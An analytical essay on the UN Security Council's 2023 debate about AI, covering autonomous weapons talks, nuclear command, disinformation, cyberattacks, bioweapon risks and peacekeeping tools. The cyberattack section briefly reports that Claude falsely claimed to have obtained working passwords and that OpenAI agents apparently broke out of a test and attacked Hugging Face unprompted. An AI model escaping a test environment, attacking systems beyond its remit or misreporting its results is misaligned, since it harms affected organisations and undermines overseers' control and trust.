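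France, Japan and Russia all referred to the CCW, but for different reasons. France wanted its expert group to produce a framework, and Japan, which had helped to block binding measures in 2021, now offered to help make rules. Russia mentioned the group to argue that the Council didn't need to duplicate its work. Russia risks little by supporting the CCW, because the consensus rule lets it block any result it opposes.

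### The overloaded operator

Speakers including those from Brazil and China wanted humans to stay in charge of AI or of weapons that use it. Only Zeng described how human control could fail even with a human in place. He said control over AI-enabled weapons had to be "adequate, effective and responsible", and that systems must avoid "cognitive overload", or giving people more information than they can take in and judge.

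If a system proposes sixty targets an hour to one officer, she has a minute per target to study the images, look for civilians and decide whether the attack is proportionate. If the first fifty look right, she will probably check the fifty-first less carefully, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. She approves every strike, so a human formally controls the weapon, but she may only be confirming the software's proposals.

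In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. The soldiers had full authority over the weapon, but little time and no good way to check the system's output.

Zeng's point is therefore more useful than another promise to keep a "human in the loop". A rule on human control has to deal with operators' working conditions, such as how many decisions they make, how long they have, what they can see besides the system's recommendation, and whether their superiors will back them if they refuse. Armies will resist some of this because they buy autonomous systems largely for their speed, and much of that speed is lost if an operator takes ten minutes over each target.

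His warning also applies to systems that a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the CCW expert group's draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Software that only recommends targets falls outside this description because a person still orders the attack, but that difference matters much less if the person has no time to think.

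### How states missed the 2026 deadline

In October 2023, Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly urged states to conclude negotiations by the end of 2026. *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), records that several delegates were still repeating the call two years later.

By then CCW members had made the date almost impossible to meet. In November 2023 they told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", that is, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in remarks the Dutch government published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group would meet for ten days a year and report to the review conference in 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, complained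 in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that members had settled for "the lowest common denominator".

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in December of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2024 resolution led to informal talks in New York that were open to states outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the talks as a forum that "abuse of consensus" could not block. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly called on CCW members to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations".

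These resolutions can't compel a state to negotiate, but the votes show how few states oppose them. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution.

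The Assembly affirmed in a separate resolution on 24 December 2024 that international law applies to other military uses of AI at every stage, from design to use, and asked Guterres to collect governments' views. This was a small step towards the multilateral process on norms for military AI that he had also recommended in 2023.

In den Bosch said in March 2026 that the deadline would realistically be missed, ThePrint reported. His group nevertheless adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. According to an automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he told delegates that the agreed elements included a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk and establish responsibility. He called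 the result "monumental".

Austria's delegate was more critical, telling the same meeting that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) also described the report as "significantly watered down". Russia accepted the elements but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. That would greatly weaken the requirement, because a government could decide that the officer with a minute per target was in control and nobody could show that it had broken the rule.

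The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In August, Guterres and Spoljaric had said it offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Delegates finished after four in the morning on 21 November.

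They agreed that the expert group should "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. These tasks go further than the 2023 mandate, but decisions still require consensus, and the states that used that rule can use it again.

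States therefore missed the 2026 deadline by a wide margin. Guterres had told the Council that they should conclude negotiations by then, but they had not yet agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) described the deadline as one for launching negotiations, which states also missed.

Some observers and former military officers now want states to consider a process outside the CCW, according to Reuters. The landmine treaty shows that this can work, and a treaty among willing states would at least bind them and might embarrass others. But ThePrint noted that European countries have been leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which never joined. Governments that feel threatened might also abandon a ban on autonomous weapons.

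Laurent Gisel of the ICRC said in August 2026 that autonomous weapons were already on the battlefield (Al-Monitor, 2026). Experts had not confirmed any case of a fully autonomous weapon targeting people directly. Such a case would be hard to confirm because the same drone might attack with or without an operator's approval, and its wreckage might not show which.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

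The CCW covers only conventional weapons, so Guterres made a separate request about nuclear ones. He urged states to agree that "human agency and control are essential for nuclear weapons and should never be withdrawn". He did not ask for a treaty on this or set a date.

Zeng, Brazil and Ecuador also raised the link between AI and nuclear weapons. Zeng said that humans should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. This rule would allow AI to help with earlier steps, such as analysing radar data. Brazil's França Danese went further and said that states should not allow even "the possibility that nuclear weapons might be linked to AI". Ecuador shared Guterres's concern about the link but proposed no specific rule.

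None of the five permanent members took up his principle, although all five have nuclear weapons. Cleverly came closest, saying that AI could disrupt "global strategic stability", which usually refers to the nuclear balance, and could help states or other groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. He didn't mention the control of existing arsenals, which Woodward had raised as a danger with reporters two weeks earlier. The American, Chinese, French and Russian speakers did not mention nuclear weapons.

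The United States, Britain and France were silent on the principle at the meeting, but they had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The American political declaration that DeLaurentis recommended to the Council then contained a similar commitment, which he didn't mention. The US government dropped that commitment from the revised declaration it published in November 2023.

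On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the United States and China had said so jointly, and an important step because China had not been part of the 2022 promise. But the statement was not a treaty, had no means of verification, and covered only the decision to use the weapons.

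That leaves out the warning systems leaders rely on to know whether an attack is under way. In 1983 Soviet computers showed American missiles approaching, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He doubted the warning partly because it showed only a handful of missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve many more. A leader with minutes to respond to a confident AI assessment, and no independent way to check it, might keep formal control but have little basis for a decision. Zeng raised the problem of overload with AI-enabled weapons generally, but it would matter most in nuclear decisions.

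In December 2025 the General Assembly addressed this gap in a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It called on nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems would remain under human control and would not start a nuclear attack by themselves. The United States and Russia voted against it.

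## Misuse by attackers and use by peacekeepers

Unlike nuclear weapons, which only a few governments have, chatbots are available to anyone with an internet connection. Most speakers on 18 July warned that criminals, terrorists or hostile states might misuse AI, and most also wanted the UN to use it to prevent conflicts and protect civilians.

They were often describing the same ability twice. Software that reads thousands of posts a minute can help a peacekeeping mission find a dangerous rumour, or help a propagandist find the people most likely to believe it. In the UN Security Council's record, every main warning about misuse has a matching hope:

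| Misuse | Speakers who warned of it | Matching use for peace |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Guterres, Britain, France, Albania and others | Detecting false stories and hate speech (Zeng, Switzerland, Ghana) |
| Cyberattacks | Guterres, France, Gabon, the United States and others | Defending networks (Zeng); blaming the right attacker (United Arab Emirates) |
| Terrorism | China, Ghana, Gabon, Mozambique and others | Detecting terrorist activity in real time (United Arab Emirates) |
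| Chemical and biological weapons | Clark, Albania, Brazil, Britain | Stopping the spread of such weapons (Britain) |

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI depends on cost, skill and timing, which differ a great deal between rows of the table.

### Disinformation

Guterres said that generative AI could be "a defining moment for disinformation and hate speech". Cleverly said there was already no doubt that AI was changing the speed, scale and spread of disinformation. Hoxha of Albania said that some countries were constantly trying to mislead the public and interfere in other countries' democratic processes, and that AI would give them "infinite possibilities".

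De Rivière of France best explained what AI adds to propaganda. It makes false material cheap to produce in bulk and can tailor each message to its recipient. Propagandists once had to choose between one leaflet for everybody and a few well-researched letters, and AI largely removes the need to choose.

His examples were weaker. He pointed to disinformation campaigns in Mali and the Central African Republic and around Russia's war against Ukraine, but he didn't say that any of them used AI. They show that people wanted to mislead others in those places and could do it with older methods. France wasn't a neutral source either. In December 2020 Facebook removed rival networks of fake accounts active in the Central African Republic, and linked some to Russia and one to people associated with the French military.

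A better example came from Ukraine in March 2022, when hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender. The video was crude, Zelensky quickly denied it, and the soldiers fought on. By the time the Council met, AI-generated text was already more convincing than video. França Danese of Brazil read out an opening paragraph about the promise and dangers of AI, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He noted some "conceptual imprecisions", but the paragraph was much like the openings of the other speeches that morning.

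Propagandists have since adopted AI. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models to write posts and comments. In June 2025 it described several more. The campaigns produced more text with fewer language mistakes, but OpenAI found little sign that this had won them a bigger audience. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its product did little harm, but the finding is plausible because even well-written posts go unread if the fake account posting them has no followers.

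People have already used AI to make disinformation, but the "instability on a vast scale" that Guterres feared is still a forecast. Even if it happened, it would be hard to show that disinformation was the cause, because nobody can rerun an election or a riot without the false posts. Speakers also tended to measure the harm by the amount of false material, although people can read only so much of it.

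Switzerland's delegate, Baeriswyl, called AI "a double-edged sword" because it can also detect false narratives and hate speech. Detection is harder than this suggests. Software may recognise an AI-generated image, but a mission still won't know whether the caption is true. A real photograph of a massacre in another country can be very effective at deceiving people when it has a false caption, and a detector of AI images would pass it. To judge the claim in the caption, someone usually has to find out what happened.

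When false posts are rare, most of a detector's warnings can also be wrong. Suppose a mission checks 10,000 posts, of which 100 are false, with software that correctly judges 95% of true posts and 95% of false ones. It will catch 95 of the false posts but wrongly flag 495 true ones, so about five out of six warnings will be mistakes. That is tolerable if staff read every flagged post before acting, but dangerous if the software deletes posts by itself.

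Somebody also has to decide what counts as false. Russia, for instance, accused Western platforms of spreading falsehoods and suppressing truths. A mission can report a rumour fairly safely if it can show the evidence, but people who already distrust the UN may believe the rumour more firmly after the UN denies it.

### Cyberattacks

Guterres was the only speaker to say that AI-enabled attacks were already hitting the UN's own operations. France expected attacks to become more sophisticated, the United States spoke of "malicious cyberoperations", and Albania feared new cyberweapons. Gabon's Ngyema Ndong correctly said that hackers had stepped up their attacks in recent years, but she didn't show that AI was the reason.

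The evidence for these warnings is now much stronger. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly one time in ten in early 2024. During 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete some tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. These scores don't translate directly into successful attacks, because a real network may have staff who notice intruders and shut them out.

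In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers, whom it believed to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only at a few decisions. Claude also made things up, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had released too little technical detail for others to check its account. Clark had told the Council that companies had this same information advantage.

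In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, showing that AI can attack a company's computers without a person directing each step. Nobody had told the agents to attack, so the incident is not evidence of misuse. A criminal who wanted the same result would need access to a comparable model and a way around its safeguards.

Zeng's hope that people would use AI to defend networks is realistic. A software owner can use a program to find weaknesses that need repair as easily as an attacker can use it to find a way in, and the owner can search before releasing the software. A big technology company will be good at this. A health ministry with old computers and two technicians may learn of fifty weaknesses and have time to repair five, so better detection could widen the gap in security between the two.

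Sharaf, of the United Arab Emirates, suggested that AI could also reduce "the misattribution of attacks". Misattribution matters more to the Council than to most bodies because a government may retaliate against a neighbour it wrongly blames. But attackers can plant false clues, including some meant to mislead software, and a wrong answer presented with high confidence could make retaliation more likely.

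Peacekeepers who use AI tools would also have to defend them against attack. Woodward's concept note warned that attackers could hijack an unsecured AI system and then shut it down or manipulate it. A mission that used such a system to track armed groups might keep relying on it after an attacker had altered it to miss one of those groups.

### Terrorists

China's Zhang said misuse of AI by terrorists or extremists would pose "a significant threat" to peace. Gabon also warned about terrorist groups, and Mozambique added that AI could help such groups recruit members. None of the three described a case. Japan had held a UN event on the subject the month before.

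Agyeman of Ghana was more specific, saying that terrorist groups in Africa "may be experimenting" with technologies that include drones. (The record has "unarmed aerial vehicles", probably a slip for "unmanned".) He had good reason to worry about drones, but they are poor evidence about AI. Islamic State was dropping grenades from small commercial drones in Iraq by 2017, with a person steering each one. AI could seriously change this by letting one person control many drones, or by keeping a drone on course after the defenders jam its radio link.

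In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. The FBI called it terrorism, and investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. The case shows that a terrorist may use a chatbot to save time on research, as other people do, but he may not have needed it, since bombers had worked without AI for more than a century.

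Guterres's warning about "horrific levels of death and destruction" goes far beyond this. To raise the death toll that much, AI would have to give a small group a capability the group couldn't otherwise get, most likely chemical or biological weapons.

### The toxic molecules in Brazil's speech

Clark told the Council that an AI system that helps people understand biology might also help them create biological weapons. Albania listed the design of "advanced biological weapons" among the possible misuses of AI. Cleverly said that AI could aid the "reckless quest for weapons of mass destruction" by states and other groups. França Danese said Brazil had "noted with alarm the news" that computers with AI could develop new poisonous compounds "in a matter of hours" and design new pathogens and molecules.

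He named no source, but he was probably referring to an experiment that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, described in a March 2022 paper. The organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland had asked the company how people might misuse drug-discovery AI, a question its scientists had never considered. They took software that normally avoids toxic molecules and made it favour them instead. Within hours it had designed 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent and others that appeared even more toxic, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022), a podcast with two of the researchers, used the same phrase as Brazil, "in a matter of hours".

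The scientists made none of the molecules. The software only predicted that they would be toxic, and such predictions can be wrong. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of cancer drug research, argues that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, but not that these particular molecules were dangerous. The experiment also did not involve pathogens, so França Danese must have had something else in mind when he mentioned them, or merged two stories.

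Within weeks of the paper's publication, Chris von Csefalvay called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" in *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), and remarked that the world already had enough chemical weapons. This is a strong objection in the case of terrorists. A group that wants to kill people does not need a new nerve agent, because the old ones work. Its problem is making one and using it without being caught or poisoned. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists and a great deal of money, but its sarin was still impure.

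The objection is weaker for governments. A state with good laboratories might want a new substance because detectors wouldn't recognise it and doctors wouldn't know how to treat it. The researchers answered the point about production by saying that many companies make chemicals to order, with few checks to stop a customer from ordering something extremely toxic.

Officials took the experiment seriously. The researchers briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, discussed it in the March 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that some AI tools could reduce the expertise people need to find harmful chemicals. They also worried that when customers operate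 automated laboratories remotely, inspectors who look for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment might see only part of the activity.

The OPCW's advisers discussed several remedies, such as checking customers' identities before giving them access to advanced tools, and screening requests for banned chemicals. These don't require settling how good the AI is, because a supplier that refuses to make a nerve agent stops a customer whether the design came from AI or an old textbook.

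### A laboratory trial with novices

Clark's warning about biology is harder to assess, because a chatbot may do very well in an exam and still be a poor guide in a laboratory. Laboratory work depends partly on skills that people learn with their hands. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

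Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments.

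The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The companies' safety filters for dangerous biology were switched off, so they can't explain why AI helped so little.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. They also made this estimate after seeing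 how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

The participants' experience helps explain the result. The models often gave wrong answers in the task that needed exact genetic sequences, and novices had no good way to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. By the end, people who had AI thought it less helpful than they had at first, and those without it were more convinced that they were missing out.

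This is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn an ordinary student into a virologist, but much weaker evidence about the danger as a whole. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. It also doesn't show how much a chatbot would help trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and may need help with only one difficult step. In May 2025 Anthropic, Clark's company, added stronger safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons.

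There is no public evidence that anyone has used AI to carry out a chemical or biological attack with mass casualties, so that part of the warnings remains a forecast. AI-assisted hacking and propaganda are established practices. It could still be reasonable to worry more about biological attacks, since one successful attack might kill more people than every hacked network and fake account so far.

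### Early warning and ceasefires

The most popular peacekeeping proposal was early warning of conflict, which Ghana, Japan, Mozambique, Gabon, Ecuador and the United States all raised. Early-warning software usually searches records of past conflicts, along with other data such as food prices or rainfall, for patterns that preceded violence, then looks for the same patterns in current data.

Gonçalves of Mozambique named a source for such records, the Social Conflict Analysis Database, which researchers compile largely from news reports. A district that journalists can't reach produces few reports, so a program may mistake it for a peaceful one, and its advice is likely to be worst where a mission most needs it. Baeriswyl said that AI will give "bad advice" if the data don't represent the place where a mission works.

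Lack of information hasn't usually been the cause of the UN's failures, though. In January 1994 the UN commander in Rwanda, Roméo Dallaire, told headquarters in New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and preparations to kill Tutsis. Headquarters refused him permission to seize the weapons, and the genocide began three months later. A computer's forecast would have been easier to ignore than a general's cable. Early warning is most useful when someone has agreed in advance how to respond, for example by sending a patrol or an envoy, and no speaker proposed this.

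Ceasefire monitoring has the same weakness. Guterres said that people were already using AI for it, and software can compare satellite images or pick out the sound of artillery faster than a person can. In eastern Ukraine, before Russia's full invasion in 2022, international monitors with cameras and drones recorded hundreds of thousands of violations. Their reports were valuable as evidence, but the shooting continued. Faster reports could help where both sides want the ceasefire to hold and need to know whether a shot was an accident, but they won't help much where one side wants to fight.

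Some of the success stories were about other technologies. Ngyema Ndong credited AI with making UN missions "ever more effective" and gave drones, night vision and geolocation as examples. Malta's examples were also drones. The UN has flown surveillance drones in the Democratic Republic of the Congo since 2013, with people operating them and studying the pictures. AI can sort through those pictures, but a mission without AI gets most of the benefit of an aerial camera.

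### Forecasting displacement and mapping violence

Project Jetson, the UN refugee agency's attempt to predict where people will flee, is a more convincing example because it deals with a narrow question. The agency began the project in Somalia in 2017. Refugees told its staff that families sell their goats before leaving because goats can't survive a long journey. The team then added goat prices to the data, since a fall in the price may mean many people are about to move.

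A forecast based on goat prices is also fragile. If traders from another region start buying goats, the price may hold up even as people leave, and staff have to know the place well to notice. Britain told the Council what Jetson was for but gave no figures for its accuracy. Aid workers can still use an imperfect forecast. If they send tents to the wrong district, they lose time and money, whereas a mistaken forecast of an attack could lead soldiers to fire on the wrong people.

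Baeriswyl announced that the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich was building a prototype analysis tool for the UN's crisis centre in New York. The tool would be used to explore how AI could help protect civilians and peacekeepers. She didn't say what data it would use or how anyone would judge whether it worked.

In a separate project, the International Committee of the Red Cross developed a tool for tracking patterns of violence through a programme with Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. It presented the tool in May 2023. Terry and Dany (2023), who work for the Red Cross, wrote that it would show faster and more accurately "who did what to whom and when". Such a record could show, for example, that attacks on clinics follow the arrival of a particular unit. It could also endanger witnesses if an armed group got hold of it.

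### Gabon's point about local ownership

Ngyema Ndong said that local communities must learn to use these technologies and make them their own, or the benefits would disappear when the peacekeepers left and the crises might return. She wanted states and local people to learn how the systems are made and distributed, which would also help them trust the technology.

Her remarks were timely because on 30 June, less than three weeks before the meeting, the Council had voted to end the UN mission in Mali at the demand of the country's government. A mission that leaves in a hurry takes its equipment, analysts and software contracts, and the local officials who depended on its warnings no longer receive them. At a Council debate in September 2025, Algeria raised the related concern that outsiders would turn Africa into a "lab rat" for testing technologies, according to the Stimson Center, an American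 think tank.

But local ownership needs a limit that she didn't mention. In many countries with peacekeepers, the government or its allies are among those who attack civilians. A system that maps where members of a minority live so that patrols can protect them would be just as useful to someone planning to drive them out. When the Taliban took Afghanistan in 2021, they captured American devices that held biometric data on Afghans, including people who had worked with foreign forces. The UN should train local people and share forecasts about floods or food, but it should be much more careful about handing over records of named people, and should sometimes destroy those records.

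### Did AI help to bring peace to Libya?

Agyeman gave the Council its only example of AI having contributed to peace in a specific country. He said that using AI to determine how Libyans would react to policies had "facilitated the peace", and that Libya's improved ranking in the 2022 Global Peace Index reflected this.

He was probably referring to online consultations that the UN mission in Libya held in 2020 and 2021. Large groups of Libyans answered a mediator's questions at the same time, and software sorted the answers to show her what different groups thought. This is a sensible use of AI because mediators spend most of their time with politicians and commanders, who all claim to speak for the people, and a consultation lets them check. However, it misses people without an internet connection, and those who live under a militia may not answer frankly.

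The index can't show that the consultations brought peace. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, compiles it from 23 indicators, such as deaths in conflict and military spending. None of them measures AI's contribution. A country can also move up the ranking because others have become more violent.

Libya had become calmer for reasons that had little to do with software. In 2019 the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the capital. His offensive collapsed in June 2020 after Turkey intervened against him, and the two sides signed a ceasefire that October. Any index that counts battle deaths would have improved after that, even without online consultations.

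The consultations dealt mainly with Libya's political future, and the political results were poor. Elections due in December 2021 didn't take place, and by the following spring Libya again had two rival governments. It would be unfair to blame the AI for this, and for the same reason Agyeman shouldn't have credited it with the ceasefire. To support his claim, he would have needed evidence tied more directly to the decisions, such as a proposal that the mediator changed because of what she learned from the consultations and that the parties then accepted.

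### What the UN does with AI now

Guterres told the Council in 2023 that the UN was already using AI for peace and security, but two years later members were still talking mainly about its potential. At the September 2025 debate, France and Britain praised AI for early warning and data analysis, while Slovenia said it could improve the logistics of complicated missions, according to the Stimson Center. Guyana suggested using it to monitor whether states carry out the Council's resolutions. Many delegates also warned about cyberattacks and disinformation that endangers peacekeepers, so AI was still being presented as both useful and dangerous, much as in 2023.

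The OPCW's advisers also wrote mostly about what their organisation could do. They proposed software to extract information from states' chemical declarations, with staff checking the results. They also thought the kind of program used in the toxic-molecule experiment could help inspectors prepare for unfamiliar nerve agents, because little public information exists about some of the agents that states added to the treaty's control list in 2020. Predictions about such substances might help the OPCW choose the right protective equipment, but it would first have to check them against reliable measurements.

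ReliefWeb, the UN's information service for aid workers, built two working prototypes for more ordinary jobs with the AI company Dataminr. One translates documents, and the other finds figures in long reports, such as how many people a disaster has affected or displaced. Neither went beyond the proof-of-concept stage. An aid worker can check a figure against the original report, but cannot check a forecast of next month's violence that way.

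## Whether the Security Council was the right place

Council members disagreed on 18 July about whether the Council should treat AI in general as a question of peace and security, though nobody objected to its existing use of new technology in its own missions. Russia doubted that it should take up AI in general. Brazil and Ghana accepted a role for the Council but wanted the General Assembly, where all 193 UN member states sit, to lead the work on rules.

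### Russia's objection

Polyanskiy told the Council that its Chamber was not an obvious place for the discussion. According to the UN Security Council's record, he complained that the British concept note contained no concrete arguments for an "organic" connection between AI and peace and security, "at least not yet". He said it only listed technological trends that could apply to any subject. In the Russian mission's own English version, *Statement by Chargé d'Affaires of the Russian Federation Dmitry Polyanskiy*, he claims that even the concept note admits this, which it does not.

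Polyanskiy was partly right about the note, since some of its examples, such as fraud detection, would suit a meeting on almost any subject. Others, such as ceasefire monitoring and false rumours about peacekeepers, concerned the Council's daily work. His test was also too strict. A virus has no inherent connection with war, but in September 2014 the Council unanimously called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, and Russia voted in favour. The UN Charter lets the Council decide what threatens the peace, so it can consider a subject's practical effects. Polyanskiy would have had a stronger argument if he had said only that nobody had yet shown AI causing a conflict.

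He also argued that the science was immature, and that governments should first work out what the risks were and how large, which would probably take years of professional discussion. The Council's later meetings partly support him, because its fifteen diplomats can't settle disagreements between leading scientists, and which side they hear depends on whom the president invites. In December 2024 the United States, as president, invited Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks, according to the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024). Nine months later South Korea invited Bengio, who said scientists still didn't know how to design AI that would not harm people, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and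 international peace and security* (2025). He and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize.

This is a good reason for the Council not to rush binding decisions about AI, but it does not justify not holding a briefing, which takes little effort and commits nobody to anything.

Finally, Polyanskiy argued that specialised forums were already doing the work. He named the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons and the Open-ended Working Group, a General Assembly body where all states could discuss the security of information technology. Duplication was a real risk, although neither group had been set up to deal with, for example, AI in nuclear command or in the design of chemical weapons.

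But this argument is hard to reconcile with his first one. Governments created both groups because they thought these technologies affected international security. If so, at least some uses of AI do too, and the only question left is who should handle them. He also weakened his first argument by accusing Western governments and companies of letting AI ignore calls on social media to kill Russians. If that was true, AI was already inflaming a war that the Council discussed regularly.

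### Three speeches and a chatbot

To support his case, Polyanskiy had asked "the primary source", meaning an AI system, whether AI threatened international peace and security. According to the reply he read out, AI "can pose certain threats to international peace and security" but could also have a positive impact. The dangers it listed were cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. Polyanskiy concluded that attempts to find a generic connection between AI and threats to peace were "somewhat artificial", and that artificial intelligence "agrees with us".

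The reply doesn't support this. He had asked a yes-or-no question and received a qualified yes with three examples. The kindest reading is that he found the list as vague as the concept note, and took it as evidence that anyone can produce such a list about anything. But the reply was still an argument for a connection, even if a vague one, and didn't concede that there was none.

Even a clear "no" would have been weak evidence, because a chatbot has no inside knowledge of what AI will do to international relations. Its answer probably reflected common opinion in 2023, and other speakers independently named the same three dangers that morning. The answer can also change with the wording of the question. Polyanskiy didn't name the system he had used, so nobody could repeat the exercise.

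Gonçalves of Mozambique had brought up chatbots earlier in the meeting, opening with "a candid disclosure" that humans alone had written his speech. He said this revealed some of the anxiety about machines taking over tasks that only people used to do. The remark would have puzzled the Chamber a year earlier. It made sense in July 2023 because delegates could no longer assume that a person had written a speech, though they had no way to check his claim.

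França Danese of Brazil opened with a paragraph that he then revealed ChatGPT had written. He used it to show how sophisticated such tools had become and to ask for humility, since even the best researchers couldn't yet assess what was coming. He also warned that AI depends on its data and that without human oversight it would be a case of "garbage in, garbage out".

The paragraph began with AI's potential for "bolstering our global security architecture", which is close to the emphasis he was about to call premature, though he didn't mention the similarity. ChatGPT may just have followed a request for a Security Council speech. Even so, his was the most successful of the three references to chatbots, because reading out a passable paragraph is enough to prove that ChatGPT can write one. Polyanskiy's argument depended on the chatbot being right about world politics, and he misreported its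 answer.

### Brazil and Ghana look to the General Assembly

Brazil objected on largely different grounds from Russia. França Danese said developers had built AI mostly for civilian use, and that its peaceful uses would probably change societies most. He therefore considered it too early to see AI "primarily through a lens of international peace and security". He asked members not to "overly securitize" the subject by concentrating discussion in the Council. In political science, to securitize something is to present it as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures outside normal politics.

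He didn't say what harm this might do, but governments that think of AI mainly as a weapon are more likely to keep research secret and restrict exports. A hospital in a poor country may then be unable to buy software that reads X-rays. Defence officials would also have more say than health or education officials.

França Danese said AI would certainly spread to military uses, and he wanted the Council to stay vigilant and respond to incidents. But he thought the General Assembly, with its universal membership, was "best suited to a structured, long-term discussion". He pointed to the Open-ended Working Group, due to meet the following week, as proof that all states could make gradual progress together even when relations between them were bad.

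Brazil only wanted to stop the Council from becoming the main forum for AI. If it had wanted to keep AI out of the Council altogether, a critic could fairly reply that the benefits of a technology don't determine who should respond when somebody misuses it. Chemistry is mostly civilian too, and the Council has still had to deal with chemical weapons in Syria.

Agyeman of Ghana said that the development of principles for AI "should not be the preserve of the Security Council", because the rest of the UN had an equal stake in the result. He also argued that AI would be hard to limit without global consensus.

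His concern had a precedent. In 2004 the Council adopted resolution 1540, which required every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Few governments objected to the aim, but some complained that fifteen states were legislating for all the others. A similar resolution on AI would be open to the same complaint, and it would cover a technology that far more people use.

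The Council's advantage is that it can bind states, while the General Assembly can generally only make recommendations. But the United States and China, where AI is most advanced, can each veto any resolution that would restrict them. The Council could therefore impose rules about AI on an armed group or a small state, but not on the governments that host the leading developers. Brazil and Ghana were right about general rules, because making them in the Council would exclude most countries from the decision without adding much power over the countries that matter most.

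### The case for the Council

Cleverly justified the meeting by saying that "AI will affect the work of the Council" and that it would challenge assumptions about defence and deterrence. This is a better argument than the one Polyanskiy attacked, because it requires only that AI affect subjects the Council already handles, not that AI be inherently linked to war.

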